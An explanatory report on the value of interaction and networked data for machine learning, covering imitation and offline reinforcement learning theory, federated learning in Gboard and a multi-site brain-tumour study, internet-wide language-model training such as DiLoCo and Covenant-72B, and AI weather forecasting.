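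The answer also depends on how the expert's effort is measured. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted each situation that the expert labels instead of each complete run. They proved that interaction then requires less effort overall, as long as an interactive label takes much less than *R*/*μ* times the effort of an ordinary one, where *R* is the greatest possible total reward and *μ* is the most reward that one mistake can lose. If a run is worth 1,000 points and a mistake loses at most 10, *R*/*μ* is 100, so an interactive label could take many times the effort of an ordinary one and still be worthwhile. On several simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

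Robots raise a further problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, which a policy can never copy exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. If a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 10% per step, it would reach 1.4 metres after 100 steps. As in the hormone example, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it faces, and any simple policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them.

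This bound applies to policies that are smooth and nearly deterministic. Committing to several actions at once avoids it, as do certain more complex random policies, and sufficiently varied demonstrations can make even plain cloning work. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable to begin with, in some cases no method can avoid exponential growth using the expert's runs alone.

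### Learning from other people's trial and error

Without an expert, a learner can still study a record of actions and rewards, whoever took the actions. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from such a record without further trials. Whether it can succeed depends mainly on coverage, which theorists measure by comparing the data with the best policy:

*C*\* = the maximum, over all situations *s* and actions *a*, of *d*\*(*s*, *a*) / *μ*(*s*, *a*).

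Here *d*\* is how often the best policy would be in situation *s* and take action *a*, and *μ* is how often that combination occurs in the data. If the best driver brakes at a certain bend in 1% of all steps and this happens in 0.01% of the steps in the data, *C*\* is at least 100. If nobody in the data ever braked there, *C*\* is infinite.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with a limited number of distinct situations. If *C*\* is finite, offline learning can get as close to the best policy as required, with an amount of data proportional to *C*\*. No algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the data if *C*\* is infinite.

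The amount of data needed to learn a task can be finite but still impractically large. Suppose a lock has ten positions and four buttons, only one button is right at each position, and a wrong press ends the attempt. In a record of random attempts, only about one in a million (1 in 4¹⁰) opens the lock. A learner that can act and see which position it has reached needs at most 40 attempts, because it can repeat the presses that worked and try at most four buttons at each new position.

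*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the general version. With *S* situations, *A* actions and runs of *T* steps, getting within *ε* of the best policy can take on the order of *A*^min(*S*−1, *T*)/*ε*² recorded runs, even with the best collection method that could be chosen in advance. The exponential growth comes from making decisions in sequence. For one-step choices, such as which advertisement to show, passively collected data is about as effective as actively collected data.

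Neural networks can generalise from situations they have seen to similar ones, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the value of any policy is a weighted sum of known features, and that the data cover every feature well. That would be enough for ordinary prediction, but the paper shows that the data required still grow exponentially with the number of steps. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the bound as (*d*/2)^*T* for *d* features and *T* steps, which is about 10 million samples for ten features and ten steps. The learner judges early actions by its own estimates of what will happen later, so errors in those estimates multiply as it works backwards.

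Better data may not help either. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows an exponential gap between offline and interactive learning even when the offline learner gets the best data distribution for the class of problems. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a hard case in which the learner has only four candidate descriptions of how valuable each action is, one of them correct. An interactive learner, unlike an offline one, can try a policy to test whether its model of the world is plausible.

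These are all worst cases that theorists built to be difficult. Che also lists conditions under which a moderate amount of data is enough. If outcomes depend linearly on known features and the data cover one good policy, the learner can do about as well as that policy. For instance, a learner trained on records of human driving could drive about as well as the people recorded.

A learner that can act still needs coverage, because it can't reinforce a success until it has stumbled on one. In an experiment described in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), language models earned a reward only for producing a particular quotation, and models that almost never produced it beforehand failed to learn it. If an active learner can't tell whether any press was right until the whole lock opens, the lock becomes just as hard for it and might take a million attempts.

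### What more machines add

The simplest argument for a network is that a million machines could make those attempts at the same time. The benefit is easy to calculate for ordinary measurements. If a machine averages 100 independent measurements, each with a typical error of 1, the average has a typical error of 1/√100, or 0.1. If 100 such machines pool their measurements, the error falls to 0.01, the same as for one machine with 10,000 measurements. The network also reaches any given accuracy in a hundredth of the time one machine would need, which theorists call a linear speed-up.

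*Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026) extends this to machines that learn by acting. In it, *M* agents explore copies of the same environment but keep their records private. Each agent sends running totals from its data to a server, which combines them into one regression and gets the same result as if it held every record. The agents communicate only when one of them has gathered enough new information, so the amount they send grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. The paper proves an upper limit on the reward each agent loses while learning, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*. With 100 agents, the limit for each is a tenth of what it would be for an agent alone.

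The word "copies" matters because pooling averages out noise but not real differences between places. Suppose the 100 machines in the measurement example are in different places, and the true value at one of them differs from the network's average by 0.2. The pooled estimate is then wrong by about 0.2 for that machine, twice the error it would have had from its own measurements alone.

Liang and colleagues' full guarantee holds only if the environments differ by no more than about √(*d*/(*MN*)), where *d* is the number of features, *M* the number of agents and *N* the number of runs per agent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is about 0.3% with 10 features, 100 agents and 10,000 runs each, and about 0.03% with 10,000 agents. Phones, hospitals and roads probably differ by much more than this, though real networks may do better than the guarantee.

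Infrequent communication also slows learning. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied *k* players trying to find the best of several slot machines. If the players communicate only once, they can learn √*k* times faster than a single player, but in general no faster than that. Learning *k* times faster takes several exchanges, so that players can stop testing machines that others have found to be poor. With 100 players, learning is 10 times faster with one exchange and 100 times faster with several. *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning* (2024) likewise proves that agents need a minimum amount of communication to learn a policy at a speed proportional to their number, though a single exchange is enough to evaluate a policy they already have.

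Networks have their biggest advantage with rare events. If something happens once in a million machine-hours, one machine will wait 114 years for it on average, and a network of a million machines will wait an hour. To collect 100 examples, which might be enough to learn from, the network needs about four days and the single machine 11,400 years.

This calculation assumes that the event is equally likely at any hour on any machine. Running a million new machines for an hour can't show which part wears out after ten years, or how the machines cope with winter if it is summer everywhere they operate. The calculation also assumes that the machines don't all miss the event for the same reason.

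Pooling can also fill gaps in coverage. Suppose one warehouse robot has worked only in the loading bay and another only among the shelves, and the best policy for a delivery passes through both. *C*\* is infinite for each robot's own records, so neither robot is guaranteed to learn the whole job offline, but it may be finite for their combined records.

### Many trials at once, or one after another

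A network can run many trials at once, but a trial can't use the result of another that hasn't finished. Suppose the engineer with the failing part now has nine test rigs. In each round she tests nine evenly spaced temperatures, which narrows the range to a tenth of its previous width. After three rounds the range is a thousandth of its original width, which would take ten rounds on a single rig. Nine times the equipment makes her about three times faster, and she runs 27 tests instead of 10. With *k* rigs, the number of rounds is log(1,000)/log(*k* + 1), rounded up.

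*Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) treats the number of rounds as a scale, from passive learning, where the learner sends every query in a single batch, to fully active learning, where it sends one query per round. Most networks would be somewhere in between.

Long sequences show the limits of parallel trials more clearly. A million machines could open the ten-position lock in one round even if they couldn't see their progress, but a 40-position lock has about 10²⁴ combinations. If the machines can see how far each attempt gets, they can try every possible continuation over the next ten positions, share the one that worked, and repeat until the lock opens after four rounds. A single machine with the same feedback needs at most 160 attempts, so a million machines are at most 40 times faster. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses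 a similar chain to prove that the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the length of the task divided by the logarithm of the number of attempts.

In some problems, parallel trials give almost no help at first. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) considers the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in *n* dimensions that may have sharp creases. For roughly the first *n*^(1/3) rounds, or about 100 rounds in a million dimensions, even an enormous number of simultaneous measurements gives no better guarantee than one measurement per round. Smoother surfaces can be easier, so the result doesn't apply to every kind of learning.

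### Differences of kind and of degree

Of these results, only the hormone example and offline learning when *C*\* is infinite meet the strictest definition of a qualitative difference, that no amount of the same kind of data would be enough. In both cases the data lack the results of certain actions, so someone has to take those actions.

The savings from choosing tests and from asking an expert for corrections are differences of degree, and so is the gap between 40 attempts at a lock and a million. Some of these differences are so large that the slower method would never finish in practice. But none of the faster methods requires a network, since a single machine that can act could give the nine injections, run the ten temperature tests and ask an expert about its own mistakes.

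The theorems about pooling also concern differences of degree. They show that *M* machines can collect data up to *M* times as fast as one if their environments are alike and they communicate often enough. For an event that one machine would encounter every 114 years, this speedup may determine whether anyone ever learns about it. But once the machines have recorded the event, a static model can train on the same records.

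## Phones, hospitals and internet-wide training: many machines, one averaged model

A static model can train on everything a network records, but only if someone can bring the records together. Privacy rules make that difficult for hospitals, and most people would not want a company to keep a copy of everything they type. Federated learning avoids this problem by sending the model to the data. A closely related method lets people on different continents train one language model over ordinary internet connections. Its training data are mostly web pages that any participant could download, so the network adds computing power but no new information.

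### One round, step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. They designed it for phones, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random sample of phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
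3. Each phone sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the result.

Hinton's averaging exactly matches training on one big machine only if the copies average after every step, which phones can't do. They upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and usually take part only while they are charging and on free wi-fi. But their processors are idle for much of the day. McMahan and colleagues had each phone do more training between rounds of averaging, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. Adding more phones to each round helped much less, with diminishing returns beyond a certain number.

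A model with a single weight, *w*, shows what the extra local training can cost. Suppose the model makes a prediction by multiplying its input by *w*. Phone A has one example, with input 1 and correct answer 10, so *w* = 10 fits it perfectly. Phone B also has one example, with input 2 and correct answer 0, which *w* = 0 fits perfectly. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, the two errors are

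½(*w* − 10)² and ½(2*w*)²,

and their gradients are *w* − 10 and 4*w*. The total error is lowest at *w* = 2.

Suppose training starts at *w* = 4 with a step size of 0.1. Phone A moves to 4.6 and phone B to 2.4, and the server averages these to 3.5. A single computer holding both examples would use the average gradient of 5 and also move to 3.5. If the server keeps averaging after every step, *w* settles at 2.

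If each phone takes five steps between exchanges, phone A gets closer to 10 and phone B closer to 0 before the server averages them, and *w* settles at about 3.1 instead of 2. If each phone trains until it can't improve any further, the phones return 10 and 0 in every round, so the average stays at 5 no matter how many rounds are run. The total error at 5 is 62.5, compared with 40 at *w* = 2.

The average goes wrong because phone B's error rises four times as steeply as phone A's when *w* moves away from each phone's best value. A good compromise therefore lies nearer to B's answer, but the finished weights, 10 and 0, don't show how steeply each error rises. If both inputs had been 1, the best compromise would have been 5, which is the average. Smaller steps reduce the problem. With five steps of size 0.01 between exchanges, *w* settles at about 2.1, though training takes longer.

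Even at *w* = 2, the model predicts 2 for phone A, where the correct answer is 10, and 4 for phone B, where the correct answer is 0. A central computer with both examples would do no better with this model. It would need another input that distinguishes the two phones, or a separate model for each.

The phones must also start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average was far worse than either of them. When they started from the same random weights, the average was clearly better than both. Networks with different starting points probably store similar knowledge in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Starting from the same weights isn't always enough if the machines average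 only once, at the end. In the worst case, the result is no better than a model from one machine, even in simple problems where every machine has the same kind of data. Patel's plan to merge what many AI workers have learned in separate jobs could run into the same problem.

### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was one of the first products to use federated learning. Typing suits the method well because people write messages differently from Wikipedia articles, so public text is a poor substitute for what they type. Nobody has to label the data either, because each prediction can be checked against the word the person types next. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes models Google built with federated learning to predict the next word, correct mistakes and suggest how to finish a sentence.

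The phones contribute text that isn't in public documents, which is an advantage of pooling experience. But a server could train on the same text directly if everyone sent it to Google, and the reason for training on phones instead is privacy.

The weight changes a phone sends can reveal what someone typed, even though the text itself stays on the phone. In a simple model with a separate weight for each word, the weights that change show which words the person used. Larger networks mix the information more thoroughly, but attacks on them are still possible. Google therefore adds two protections. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of many phones' changes without access to any individual phone's change. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the finished model by capping the size of each phone's change and adding random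 noise.

The noise makes the model less accurate, but this effect shrinks as more phones take part. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise added to the sum has a typical size of 50. With 1,000 phones, the noise in the average is 0.05, which might obscure much of what the phones learned. With 100,000 phones, it is 0.0005.

This protection also removes part of a large network's theoretical advantage. A million machines can record an event that one machine would take a century to encounter. But if only one phone records it, the event adds at most 1 to a sum with noise of 50, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This is deliberate, because the rare event might be someone's password. A new slang word that 5,000 phones have recorded can add up to 5,000, so the model can still learn it. A private network can therefore learn about things that are rare for each person if they happen to enough people.

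Sampling phones uniformly at random is also difficult, because phones are available only at certain times, and those times are related to what people type. Speakers of American and British English, for example, tend to charge their phones at different hours. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a switch to DP-FTRL, a training method whose privacy guarantee does not require such sampling. The keyboard project also groups its work by language and location, which should keep some of the largest differences out of any one average.

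Zhang and colleagues expected trusted execution environments to play a larger part as keyboards adopted generative AI. These are sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. If they are secure enough, phones could send their text to a server that trains on all of it at once inside a sealed area. Phones would still have to collect the text, but averaging would be unnecessary.

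### Brain tumours at 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain, but its incidence is only about 3 in 100,000 people, so a single hospital has few scans for training a model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. They trained a model to outline three regions on each patient's set of four MRI scans: the part of the tumour that brightens when doctors inject a contrast agent, the core that surgeons may remove, and the whole tumour with the affected tissue around it, which matters for radiotherapy.

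The team started with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. Another 49 sites then trained it further on their own patients. The public cases stayed in the federation as an extra participant so that the model would not lose what it had learned from them. The team then tested the model on 590 patients from the remaining six sites, which had taken no part in training, to see how it would perform at unfamiliar hospitals.

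The team scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlined regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model and a doctor each mark 100 cubic millimetres and 80 of those coincide, the score is 0.8. The public model averaged 0.62 for the tumour core on patients the sites kept out of training. The federated model improved on this by 33%, which would bring it to about 0.82. At the six unfamiliar sites, it scored higher than the public model by 27% for the core, 15% for the bright region and 16% for the whole tumour.

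These gains are large, but they mostly show that training on thousands of cases is better than training on 231. They provide little evidence about whether a federation is better than a single computer with the same scans. They also don't show that a federation needs to be this large. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, did about as well on a test set of 154 patients as the final model, which was trained on more than twice as many cases. The difference was not statistically significant.

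One explanation is that later patients were too similar to earlier ones to teach the model much. Another is that the test could not detect further progress. Different doctors' outlines of the same tumour differ by about 28%, and one doctor's repeated outlines differ by about 20%. The intermediate model's errors were already within that range, so a better model might not have scored higher.

The team also compared the full federation with a stronger baseline. The four largest sites, each with more than 200 cases, trained their own copies of the public model without exchanging weights. The four copies' combined predictions did not differ significantly from the full federation's. A test on 154 patients could easily miss a small difference. The four sites were also major cancer centres with experienced laboratories, and they started from a public model that already drew on data from 16 sites.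 Still, for this task, a few good datasets and one exchange at the end seem to have provided most of the benefit.

Pati and colleagues did not train a central model on the same scans for comparison, because the sites had joined on the understanding that their data would stay on site. They rely instead on earlier simulations by members of the team, including those in *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), where federated and central training performed almost identically at outlining glioblastomas. Central pooling would therefore probably have worked as well as federated training here.

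Pooling the data centrally might have worked slightly better, because people could have inspected it. One site with 46 patients had submitted badly drawn outlines, which the team discovered only after training, when they looked for sites where the shared model scored poorly. The mistakes had no obvious effect on the shared model, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without them. Running the federation also took a lot of human work, including security interviews at the sites, lessons in marking tumours, and a large volume of email. Central pooling would have required its own legal work.

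The medical case for pooling is still strong and may be getting stronger. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, points out that genetic profiling divides common cancers into many rarer ones. Each hospital then has fewer patients of any one type. Tumour models also still struggle at new hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. Adding a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner may help more with this than adding another thousand patients scanned on a familiar one.

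### Language models over ordinary internet connections

The chips in a data centre exchange gradients after every training step, and a home internet connection is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

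The usual solution is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes as a variant of federated averaging. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the text for, say, 100 steps, and the sites then average their changes. DiLoCo treats this average as a gradient and applies momentum, so part of each earlier change carries over into the next. If the average change keeps pointing in the same direction, the model moves further that way each round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, note that this gives much better models than simply adopting the average.

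Prime Intellect, a company that promotes decentralised training, used DiLoCo for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that trained on a trillion tokens. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes, so communication took up about 16% of the time. Epoch AI rates the model as about equal to a centrally trained one from the same period with similar compute.

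For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved an existing model with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines produced attempts at problems, and a smaller group used the scored attempts to update the weights. This division suits slow connections because the machines making the attempts can use weights that are a few updates old. But the company did a later, larger run, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

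Covenant-72B was the largest model trained over the internet, by total compute, when Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in March 2026 (*Covenant-72B*). It has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the training, but *ImportAI 449* (2026) puts the number of participants at about 20, so an "internet-wide" run can be a rather small network.

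Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. That makes 896 bits, while sending all 4,096 at full precision would take 131,072, or 146 times as many. The participant added most of the unsent remainder to its next set of changes, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

Open participation means that strangers may cheat, a problem a company doesn't have in its own data centre. The project paid contributors through a blockchain, so someone could try to earn money by copying another participant's work. To prevent this, a validator tested a sample of the submitted changes to see whether each improved the model, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to its contributor than on other text. If it didn't help more on the assigned text, the contributor had probably not done the assigned training,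 and received a negative score.

Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with other internet-trained models and with two trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
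|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than the data-centre models on the exam and slightly worse on HellaSwag. We can't learn much about distributed training from either difference, because the models were trained on different text. Covenant-72B finished its training on text that included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have helped with exam questions. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and Import AI judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

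### The same model, trained together and apart

Douillard and colleagues at Google ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once on eight groups of chips that exchanged weight changes only occasionally. The ordinary model averaged 70.1% on seven text benchmarks, and the one trained on separate groups averaged 69.8%. On image benchmarks, they scored 58.7% and 58.8%. The two methods also performed about equally well with models of 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

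The divided system copes better with broken hardware. If each chip fails once a year, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Each failure interrupts every chip in ordinary training, but only one of the eight groups in the divided system. In simulations of such a run, the chips did useful work 58% of the time with ordinary training and 88% with the divided system. The resulting models were equally capable, but the divided system would finish sooner.

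Epoch AI is less optimistic about dividing the work. Drawing on experiments from 2025, it estimates that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to get the same result. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Google's newer system combines the changes differently, and its team found that the gap between split and single-site training narrows as models grow. This may explain why they saw almost no loss, though they didn't test anything close to 10,000 sites.

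Some distributed runs have beaten ordinary training. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With four machines that exchanged changes every 128 steps, DiLoCo reached 33.33, compared with 34.12 for ordinary training. With two machines, it did worse than ordinary training, at 35.35 compared with 34.13. When the machines waited 512 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training with both two and four machines. Lidin and colleagues also mention small experiments in which their method improved some benchmark scores over ordinary training on the same data.

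These improvements are small and inconsistent, and distance can't be their cause. The better runs used a different training algorithm, which a single data centre could also use by dividing its chips into four groups. One site with the same data and total computing power could reproduce any distributed run step by step. A distributed run can therefore produce a better model than any central one only if it has data or processors that no central site can get.

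### How much computing a network can gather

In principle, a network could use far more processors than any single site. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, while the largest data centres had about 300,000. If all those chips, spread across 10,000 sites, trained one model, and dividing the work wasted five-sixths of their computing power, they would still do about nine times as much useful work as the largest data centre.

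Actual networks are nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is within the range of the earlier internet runs that Epoch AI estimated used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of 2025. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could repeat the training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, 23 times a month. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a newer internet run that trains a model with 100 billion weights by spreading its layers over single chips around the world. The run reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre, but it is an early run, and the model's size alone doesn't make it more capable than Covenant-72B.

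Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. At those rates it would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, because organisers would have to recruit an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project. At its peak it had enough power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data centre large enough for a leading model in 2025. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI project would have to offer a comparable reward.

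Electricity gives large AI companies another reason to divide their training, since it is easier to find one gigawatt of power in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers had already trained several leading models across more than one data centre. These companies own all the sites and can connect them with dedicated fibre-optic cables, so they avoid most of the bandwidth and trust problems that volunteers face.

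## Weather forecasting: a frozen model fed by a global sensor network

Unlike internet-wide training, weather forecasting needs a network for its sensors rather than its processors. A current AI model can produce a ten-day forecast on a single chip in under a minute, but it has to start from recent measurements from around the world. The model's weights don't change from day to day, so weather forecasting shows how much live input can do without any learning.

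### Turning measurements into a starting point

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services, receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality checks, about 60 million are available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *From space to forecast*. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys take direct readings, which help forecasters detect biases in the satellite instruments.

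The sensors have to cover the whole world because weather travels. The disturbances that matter most for forecast errors move at about 50 metres per second, or 4,300 km a day. Tomorrow's weather in London therefore depends on today's conditions over the Atlantic, and next week's could depend on conditions almost anywhere, so a single excellent weather station can't replace the network.

Data assimilation merges the observations into one estimate of the atmosphere, called an analysis. Observations have gaps and errors, so the process starts from the previous forecast and corrects it. Suppose that forecast puts the temperature over a town at 10°C, with a typical error of 2°, and a weather station there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1°. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each number by one over its squared error:

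(10/2² + 13/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 12.4°C.

This estimate is typically off by about 0.9°, less than either source. The reading also raises the estimate for nearby places, where the forecast was probably too cold as well.

Satellites are harder to use because they measure radiation, not temperature. The assimilation system calculates the radiation a satellite would have detected if the forecast were right, and uses the difference between that and the actual measurement to correct the forecast. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the state of the atmosphere whose development over a 12-hour window best fits all the observations.

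Each analysis builds on the previous forecast, so it retains some information from earlier observations. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this information may last only about four days. The system therefore accumulates information from its sensors in the analysis rather than in the model's weights.

### Decades of past weather, then frozen weights

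AI forecast models learn mainly from reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that researchers make by running one assimilation system over old observations. During training, a model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state at a later time, typically six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, the model repeats this step with its own prediction as the input.

ECMWF trained its main AI ensemble on a reanalysis covering 1979 to 2017 and on its own daily analyses from 2016 to 2023, according to *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. In daily use, the model starts from the latest analysis and its weights don't change.

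Several such models were in operational use in late 2026. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, or AIFS, has issued single forecasts since February 2025 and ensembles of 51 forecasts since July 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based system, the IFS, for most variables up to 15 days ahead. AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km for the IFS.

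The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models in December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how NOAA built one of them by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, forecasts from NOAA's AI ensemble stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those from its physics-based ensemble, and a combination of the two beat both.

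Google's WeatherNext 3 appears to be more accurate still. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the second version of ECMWF's AI ensemble on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. For conditions above the surface, Google's model had errors about 10% lower on average over the first week of each forecast, though six summer weeks are a small sample. In a test covering all of 2024, at stations Google had left out of training, its short-range forecasts of temperature near the ground had errors up to 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

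A frozen model can fail when the distribution of its live input shifts, even if the weather itself has not changed. After AIFS went into use, ECMWF updated the physics-based system that produces the analyses, which changed their soil moisture values. AIFS then began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". A corrected version followed in August 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

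When ECMWF next changed the physics-based system, in May 2026, it fine-tuned its AI ensemble on analyses from the new version and switched to the new versions of both systems on the same day. The weights used in operational forecasting are therefore frozen between releases, but engineers have to update them.

### Same weights, different starting data

Researchers can measure the value of live input separately from learning by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only its starting data. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) did this with three existing AI models, starting each from a standard reanalysis and then from a less accurate analysis produced by a neural network from a smaller set of sensors. With the less accurate start, the models lost about 12 to 24 hours of forecast lead time. At the upper end, a three-day forecast was only as good as a four-day forecast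 from the reanalysis.

Errors in the starting state matter so much because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecast errors roughly double each day, so after *t* days

error(*t*) ≈ error(0) × 2^*t*.

A starting error that is 50% larger therefore shortens the useful forecast by log₂(1.5) days, or about 14 hours, and one twice as large shortens it by a full day. For winds and temperatures high in the atmosphere, the neural network's analyses differed from the reanalysis by 50 to 100% more than ECMWF's own analyses. The measured loss roughly matches this rule, although the reanalysis is only an estimate of the true weather.

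Rasp and colleagues tested fresher data in a similar way. A standard analysis is always 6 to 12 hours out of date, because ECMWF produces one only every six hours and needs time to process it. WeatherNext 3 also uses satellite images that are about an hour old, so it can start a new forecast every hour. Hourly starts gained two to three hours in forecasting rain over an identical model that started only every six hours, close to the average reduction in the age of the data. Both models had the same weights, so the weights can't explain the gain.

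A frozen model with no live input could predict little more than the usual weather for the time of year. As with the earthquake alarm, more training on old records would not fix this. By the strictest definition, the live network therefore makes the model qualitatively more capable without changing its weights.

Training can make live data more useful. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes an assimilation model that produced better analyses after training on simulated as well as real satellite observations. When the researchers withheld data from certain instruments, the improved model lost much more accuracy than the original, apparently because it had learned to extract more information from those instruments.

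A bigger sensor network can't collect training data much faster, because there is only one atmosphere. Gupta and colleagues point out that twenty years of records contain only about 7,300 days. More sensors would show each day in greater detail but would not add days. Gupta and colleagues also found that their assimilation model had overfitted, or partly memorised, the largest weather patterns in its training data. Another group's forecast model overfitted clearly when trained on 10 years of simulated weather, and much less with 100 years. Extra simulated years may therefore reduce overfitting more than extra sensors would.

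### Forecasting without an analysis

Some researchers are trying to eliminate conventional data assimilation, which Gupta and colleagues say takes roughly 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational system. Conventional assimilation also passes its biases on to any AI model trained on its results.

Allen and colleagues' Aardvark Weather replaces the whole forecasting process with neural networks. One network estimates the current state of the atmosphere from raw observations, another moves it forward a day at a time, and a third makes forecasts for particular places. Aardvark was trained partly on a reanalysis, but it runs without a physics-based system. In a test on 2018 weather, with only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, it matched or beat the main US physics-based model on most measures and came close to ECMWF's on most variables.

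Aardvark's grid was coarse, at 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km at the equator. Gupta and colleagues also object that it matches ECMWF only at the longest ranges, where its forecasts are blurred. Blurring can reduce the average error because a vague forecast is penalised less than one that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place.

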